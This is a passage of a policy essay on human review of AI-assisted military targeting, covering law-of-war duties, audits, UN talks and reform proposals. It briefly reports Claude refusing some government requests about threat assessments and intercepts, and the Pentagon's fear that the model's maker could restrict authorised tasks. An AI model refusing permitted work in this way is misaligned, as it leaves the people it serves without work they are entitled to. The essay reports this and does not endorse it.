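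In June President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that it orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to keep AI systems reliable and controllable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, but no reissued directive is publicly known. Section 251 of the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the policy.

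In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. But a clearer definition alone would not bring Maven under the directive. The Pentagon would also have to narrow the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, or write a separate rule for them.

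### What a commander must verify

The duty to take feasible precautions has no such exclusion. It binds the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever tools they use, so it applies whether or not Maven is a weapon system.

Commanders have to verify facts about the target. If it is a depot, for example, they must check whether the army uses it now, and a matching database entry is only evidence of that. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 Protocol advises commanders to seek more information even when their doubt is slight. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required them to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets a percentage threshold for certainty, so a high score from the software is not enough to establish that a target is military.

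Lawyers usually judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. They do not apply hindsight, but they may fault a commander for failing to ask questions. A reasonable commander who receives a recommendation to bomb the depot would want to know the date of the newest image, whether any evidence came from outside the system, how often the software has been wrong about similar sites, and which checks it does not perform. If staff only assume that the software checks everything, somebody needs to find out whether it does.

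The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how far a commander may rely on others. US intelligence officers had located the wrong building, and the databases used to check their work did not contain the embassy's current address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's campaign and saw no basis for blaming the aircrew. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible was inappropriate because another agency had given them wrong information.

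A commander who relied on Maven in good faith could make a similar defence. But the committee considered only criminal responsibility. A state can break the law or owe compensation even if none of its officers committed a crime, and the United States paid China for the damage. The committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On that view, the people who built a process with no way to correct old records are at fault, even though an officer who approves a wrong target after a reasonable check may be blameless.

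A lack of time can excuse a limited check, because "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. The excuse is strongest for a crew facing a possible missile one minute away. It is weak for an attack on a building that has been on a target list for years, since staff could have checked it long before the order came.

The hardest case is a shortage of time that the attacker created. Suppose a commander knows that the staff can properly check 40 targets in a day but orders attacks on 400. Each reviewer can truthfully say they lacked time, but the commander chose the pace. The law allows military considerations, including the value of a sudden, massive attack. But, as at Minab, that value would not explain why an attack on a building whose status was in doubt could not wait a day.

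Legal scholars disagree about how much of this the existing test can handle. Dorsey and Bo worry that software can push people out of legally important decisions even when a person formally approves them. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar and former US Air Force lawyer, took a more permissive view in a 2024 article on the Gospel and Lavender, arguing that the law does not forbid such tools in themselves and that their legality depends on how people use them.

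Like Schmitt, Dorsey and Bo are concerned with use, but they differ from him over whether it is enough to examine one attack at a time. Suppose a commander approves 100 targets and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A defender might call any one approval reasonable, but the commander should expect about ten wrong attacks, and the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.003 per cent. Schmitt's approach follows the treaty more closely, because the treaty's duties apply to attacks, not campaigns. It is less satisfactory when software nominates so many targets that some errors are practically certain, unless "everything feasible" also covers the choice of threshold and the number of reviewers.

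### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also restrict military use through its contract. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favourable to the Pentagon, the company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

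When the talks failed in February 2026, Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon made the designation formal in early March. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in military work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label, which is more often applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

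The Pentagon argued that a commander could not depend on software whose maker had built in its own restrictions, but it did not accuse Anthropic of secret sabotage. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a refusal during an operation could delay staff when they have no time to spare. But refusing to summarise an intercept is a different problem from a contractual ban on autonomous weapons, and dropping the ban would not necessarily have stopped the refusals.

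Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one of the designations unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk largely in terms of hostile or malicious conduct.

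On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that this law concerns what a supplier does, not why. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

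As of that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies could still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither the two judgments nor the disputed limit settled how much human control an attack requires. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still let an officer approve a thousand machine-ranked targets by clicking "accept" on each one. It would not have prevented a 20-second check, or the approval of a school as a target based on an old record, because a person formally made each decision. The Pentagon also says that its AI does not select targets autonomously, so the two sides were closer on current targeting practice than the lawsuits suggest.

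The limit still has some value as a future safeguard, given the doctrine approved in April. It is also easier to write into a contract than a demand for careful review. Engineers can check whether a weapon fires without approval, but a supplier outside a classified network is unlikely to find out whether the officer who approved an attack looked at the evidence. Removing Claude does not improve that officer's review, because the Pentagon can give the same tasks to another company's model.

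### What auditors found

The Pentagon has guidelines that cover decision support. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including testing and real-time monitoring. The tenets apply to AI projects whether or not they are weapons. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, examines how the Pentagon follows them. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February, and the auditors give Maven as an example.

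KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the US broadcaster NPR, gives the main answers from a survey of officials from ten projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
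| Had requirements that did not align with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

A team that has looked for risks should find some, so the first answer is not necessarily a bad sign. The third answer is more worrying, because without monitoring nobody would notice if a system became less accurate.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the true share with misaligned requirements could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey did not measure how well people review targets.

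Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets were a memo and "not a department instruction". The office that promotes them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council where parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

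The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and officials had told the auditors that the vacancies were unlikely to be filled during a reorganisation. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should mean operationally effective AI. His view fits testing, since a commander gains nothing from a fast system that misidentifies targets, but longer reviews are harder to reconcile with speed.

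Congress has mostly legislated about weapons and reports. Besides the rule on changes to the directive, it has required periodic reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for 2025). Those reports need not mention Maven. The House defence bill would set a deadline for the Minab report, which would provide information about one failure, but the provision does not set a standard for reviewing targets. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI, which it could do without settling what "appropriate" judgement means.

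### The UN talks

International negotiators have made the same distinction between weapons and advice. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the subject of the talks much as the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, so that description excludes software that recommends a target to an officer.

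The treaty's members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. The conference ended early on 21 November, giving the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

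The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, an army could still use software to nominate people as targets, as Israeli officers say the Lavender system did, if an officer approved each attack.

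Many states support a treaty, but several of the main military powers do not. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. In Geneva, however, the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, but a treaty would have less effect on the states that make and use the most advanced systems if those states did not join.

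Decision support is more likely to get attention in separate discussions of military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole, and states have since discussed the subject informally in Geneva. A series of international summits has also addressed military AI. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

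An earlier declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses weak review more directly. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. But it is not legally binding, and a state could comply by running a training course without giving its reviewers any more time or evidence.

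## Proposals for making review work at higher speed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions growing concern that people are losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that one witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, said an approval button does not demonstrate control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about the compressed time for decisions, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston spoke about auditing and training.

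Mysyshyn's remark challenges the Pentagon's usual answer. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth had told senators that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A click shows who approved an attack, but not what that person looked at or whether they could realistically have refused. Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have suggested several ways to make approval more meaningful, which differ considerably in the errors they would catch and the time they would take.

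### Longer checks for doubtful targets

Staff could sort nominations before review by how much checking each one needs. A missile launcher photographed an hour ago in empty desert would get a short check, while a building in a town, or anything whose identity was uncertain, would get a long one. This would help with errors that a reviewer could find given more time, without adding to total review time.

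Suppose a cell has 100 nominations, 10 of them doubtful, and 300 minutes to review them. If reviewers divide the time equally, each nomination gets 3 minutes. If they spend 1 minute on each of the 90 clear cases, they have 210 minutes left, or 21 minutes for each doubtful one. In 21 minutes an analyst might compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, which is hardly possible in 3.

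The benefit depends on who decides which cases are doubtful. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of the 100 nominations are wrong, and that a check catches 10 per cent of errors in 1 minute, 30 per cent in 3 minutes and 80 per cent in 21 minutes. If k of the ten wrong nominations are among the ten that get a long check, then on average

errors caught = 0.8k + 0.1(10 − k) = 1 + 0.7k.

| How the cell divides its time | Wrong nominations given a long check | Errors caught, out of 10 |
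|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none (3 minutes each) | 3 |
| Perfect sorting | 10 | 8 |
| Sorting by the machine's confidence, which picks out two errors | 2 | 2.4 |
| Sorting by the machine's confidence, which picks out none | 0 | 1 |

Sorting by confidence beats equal shares only if it sends at least three of the ten errors to the long check. It may well send fewer, because a model can be confident and wrong, as the US Air Force's experimental targeting model was. A score based on an image also does not show whether the target record is out of date. Reviewers might then spend 21 minutes on each blurred picture of a real depot and one minute on a sharp picture of a school.

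A Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). This helps when the software's uncertainty reliably indicates its errors, but it could miss errors made with high confidence. The bill's restrictions also exclude semi-autonomous systems. Some arms control experts told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds could make recent Senate proposals ineffective.

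Staff can choose which targets get a long check using facts other than the machine's confidence, such as the age of the newest image, the number of people living nearby and whether a second source supports the identification. The Minab school would probably have qualified because its record had gone uncorrected for years.

They can also fully check a few "clear" cases drawn at random. Checking two a day would reduce the time for each doubtful case from 21 minutes to 17. If eight of the 90 clear nominations were wrong, two random draws would include at least one of them only 17 per cent of the time, but over ten such days the chance would be about 85 per cent. Random checks would therefore prevent few errors, but they could reveal that the sorting was failing.

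### A limit on nominations per reviewer

A commander could also set a minimum time for each check and limit each reviewer's workload to match. At ten minutes a check, a reviewer could assess 72 nominations in a 12-hour shift without breaks. The limit would address hurried approval, since the queue calculation for Maven showed how much pressure a backlog puts on staff to shorten checks. A fixed limit would also give reviewers grounds to resist a superior who demands more targets.

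The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks when human validation becomes a fiction. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 2,000 hours a week, which would require about 24 people working 12 hours every day. An army could find that many people, but a moving vehicle would often be gone before the check was finished.

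According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That is correct if one commander approves every strike in turn. If 20 people shared the decisions around the clock, each decision could have nearly 29 minutes. More reviewers can therefore give each decision much more time, provided that they have real authority and one overloaded person does not still make every final decision.

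*AI Decision Support Systems*, by the policy researchers Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets in all six phases of the cycle in US doctrine would take 1,000 hours, a day's work for more than 80 people on 12-hour shifts. Repeated review could catch an error introduced late in the cycle, but not one in a record that every reviewer used, as at Minab.

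A limit on review does not reduce the number of possible targets. If software nominates 400 and a reviewer may check only 72, somebody has to decide what happens to the other 328. If the software shows only the 72 it ranks highest, its ranking becomes more important, and a real threat may be among the targets nobody sees. A limit suits planned strikes on fixed sites much better than air defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

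### A second check from independent data

In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This requirement addresses errors in the evidence, which nobody can find by rereading the nomination. Verifying a fixed building this way might take about half an hour.

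The Chinese ship case supports the idea, since officials stopped the boarding after going back to the original intelligence. A law might work better than an internal rule because Congress could not change it as quickly. The Israeli military, for example, reportedly relaxed its rule for confirming Lavender's predictions at the start of the war.

Requiring a non-AI check on targets nominated by an algorithm would not guarantee that the check is independent. A commander could have checked the Minab school against the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, with no AI involved, and found the same false description. The rule might not have applied to the school anyway, because nobody has established that an algorithm nominated it. A better rule would cover every target, whoever proposed it, and require recent evidence from outside the target record.

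The bill exempts missile defence, which is reasonable because a crew with one minute to act cannot wait for a second source. But the exemption would also have covered both Patriot crews who shot down friendly jets. Those crews needed better data and classification rules before the aircraft appeared.

### Software that looks for reasons not to attack

The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. If the proposed target were a building, the software might search public maps, business listings, websites and recent images for signs of civilian use. If it found a school's website, for example, it could show the site next to the nomination before anyone approved the target.

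The search might take seconds, but people would still have to check the warnings. Suppose that ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the software flags eight of these along with 10 per cent of the 990 correct ones. Staff would receive 107 warnings, 99 of them false. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 36 hours, or a 12-hour day for three analysts. That seems worthwhile for planned strikes, because a false warning wastes minutes or delays an attack, while a strike on a missed school can kill many people.

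There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab has reportedly caught some anomalies, but no error rate is public. The software can search only the data it can reach. CSET's studies of ammunition supply and air planning found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which was in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units. A search limited to Maven's own records would have missed the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site.

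War on the Rocks acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A critic that receives only the final recommendation cannot warn about a better option that another program has already removed.

Reviewers may also assume that the software has cleared any nomination that carries no warning. In the example, two wrong nominations pass without one. The display should list which sources the software searched and how recent they were. Warnings should also be harder to ignore, since people reportedly ignored or bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. The system could block the order until an officer wrote down why the warning did not apply. That would take perhaps a minute, though a hurried officer could type the same sentence every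 time.

### Labels and logs

Reports could label the parts that a machine produced. Commanders in the ship case did not know that a chatbot was involved, and senior Israeli officers could not tell algorithmic findings from human ones. A Senate bill from Adam Schiff would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions, according to Just Security. Labelling would take almost no time if software did it automatically.

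A label that says only "AI-generated" would probably change little. In the West Point experiment, cadets treated advice from an AI and advice from a person almost the same. As more reports involve AI, readers would also see the label on nearly everything and stop noticing it. A label such as "Chatbot's reading of a cargo manifest; nobody has opened the manifest" would be more useful, because the reader would know what to check next. Software could generate part of that label by recording which documents an analyst opened.

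Logs help people examine an attack afterwards. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require the Pentagon to keep records of its decision-making and target selection for later review, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It would also require a new review after significant changes to the AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the software's reasoning to be preserved in readable form and a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

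To reconstruct an attack, investigators would need the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the model version, the time spent on the review and any warnings the reviewer overrode. Software can log most of this without slowing anyone down. Past investigations make a strong case for keeping such logs. Investigators used recordings from USS Vincennes to establish that the airliner was climbing, although the crew remembered it descending. War on the Rocks cites the US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed.

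It may be harder to reconstruct what a model did. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) observes that engineers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. A model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise the problem and suggest requiring suppliers to declare how far anyone can interpret their models.

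Logs cannot prevent the first mistaken attack, and they prevent later ones only if someone with the power to change the process reads them. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository of incidents in which AI systems fail. It could help units learn from each other's errors, although an outdated record like the one at Minab might not count as an AI failure.

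*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause could prevent similar harm while investigators look for the cause. It would also delay operations more than the other proposals, since a commander could lose an important tool during a campaign. Suspending only strikes that rely on the same kind of record would cause less delay, if investigators could identify the suspect records quickly.

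### Planted errors

Reviewers seldom find mistakes in a reliable system, so they get little practice and their commander cannot tell how careful they are. To counter automation bias, a trainer could mix in nominations known to be wrong and record which ones the reviewers approve. Airport screening software does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

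Planting five errors among each day's 100 nominations would take 15 minutes, at 3 minutes per error. After 20 days the cell would have reviewed 100 planted errors. If it had caught 50, its true rate of catching errors of that kind would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. This estimate would be much more precise than one based on the few real errors in an ordinary trial.

Trainers can plant only the errors they think of. A reviewer who gets better at spotting blurred images may still miss a school inside an old military boundary unless someone has built an example from a case like Minab. In live operations, somebody might also attack a planted target, so the system would have to block any fire order for it. Exercises avoid that danger, but people may take more care when they know they are in one.

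According to Just Security, most of the current Senate proposals require training on a system's capabilities and limits but do not describe how that training should address automation bias. One bill, from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess when AI improves or degrades human performance. Testing reviewers with planted errors could provide some of the evidence for that assessment.

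They would also be useful under a bill from Elissa Slotkin, which would require proof that AI systems for the use of force make errors no more often than trained operators. That comparison leaves out what happens when operators supervise the system. It also covers only the rate of errors, so the total can still rise if the software nominates many more targets.

### Control through limits set in advance

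These measures all try to improve how people approve individual attacks. A rival view is that people exercise better control beforehand, when they have time to think, by limiting where a system may be used, for how long and against what. A commander might allow a ship's defences to fire automatically, with nobody approving each shot, but only for two hours, over a defined area of open sea, and at objects with the speed and path of an anti-ship missile.

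The Tornado shootdown supports this view. Before the war, engineers and officers could have narrowed Patriot's broad criteria for identifying a missile, and that would probably have protected the aircraft better than relying on the crew's hurried approval did.

Similar limits could restrict what decision-support software may nominate. A rule might exclude every site within 200 metres of a mapped school unless someone had examined a recent image. If such rules removed 40 of 100 nominations, reviewers with the 300 minutes in the earlier example could spend five minutes on each of the remaining 60. Staff would need time to write and update the rules, but very little to apply them during the attack. The rules also depend on accurate maps from sources other than the target database.

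Software can enforce a limit on place or time with satellite navigation and a clock. A limit on target type is less secure because the system has to recognise the target. A rule that permits attacks only on military lorries gives little protection if the system cannot distinguish them from civilian ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that AI systems are "trained, not programmed", so nobody can reliably predict their behaviour in conditions unlike those of their training. The group is concerned about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from the narrow conditions of air defence to cities and ground operations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns of poor reliability in unfamiliar environments.

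### Judgements that have to wait

Circumstances can also change after a commander sets the limits. A family may arrive at a site, or soldiers there may surrender. Suppose that important changes like these happen at random, once a day on average. The chance of at least one change is then 22 per cent in the six hours after a decision, but less than 1 per cent in the first ten minutes. An attacker can fulfil the legal duty to call off an attack only if somebody can notice such changes.

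In 2016, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations (Common Dreams, 2016). She did not reject rules set in advance, and her speech at the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons welcomed a draft that combined prohibitions and regulations with an emphasis on the human role in using force (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The organisation's briefing for separate talks on military AI, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), also supports testing, legal review and auditing.

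Wood and Rebera give a philosophical reason for leaving some judgements to people. Software may correctly identify enemy fighters who can lawfully be attacked, but miss something that bears on whether they should be. They argue that a person with experience and good character can recognise this in ways that no rulebook captures, and that engineers would probably have programmed this ability if it could be codified. Their last claim is doubtful, because engineers may lack the data or the methods, but a rule written in advance can still cover only what its writers foresaw.

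The War on the Rocks article describes a case in which a commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound and a strike would be lawful. He is also in secret ceasefire talks, the compound is near a culturally significant site, and he is about to leave. Somebody has to weigh the value of killing him against the probable collapse of the talks. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. The person approving the strike would need to know about the talks, which a junior analyst might not discover even in a long review. Experts who spoke to Lyngaas said that people should never hand over to a machine the decision about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

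These proposals do not give reviewers more time. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason not to give every nomination equal attention. Limits set in advance can exclude many attacks that nobody should be considering, leaving people more time for those that depend on who is present and how much harm is acceptable. Most of the useful judgement about a missile approaching a ship over open water has to be made beforehand, whereas a person reviewing a building in a town can usually wait for another image.
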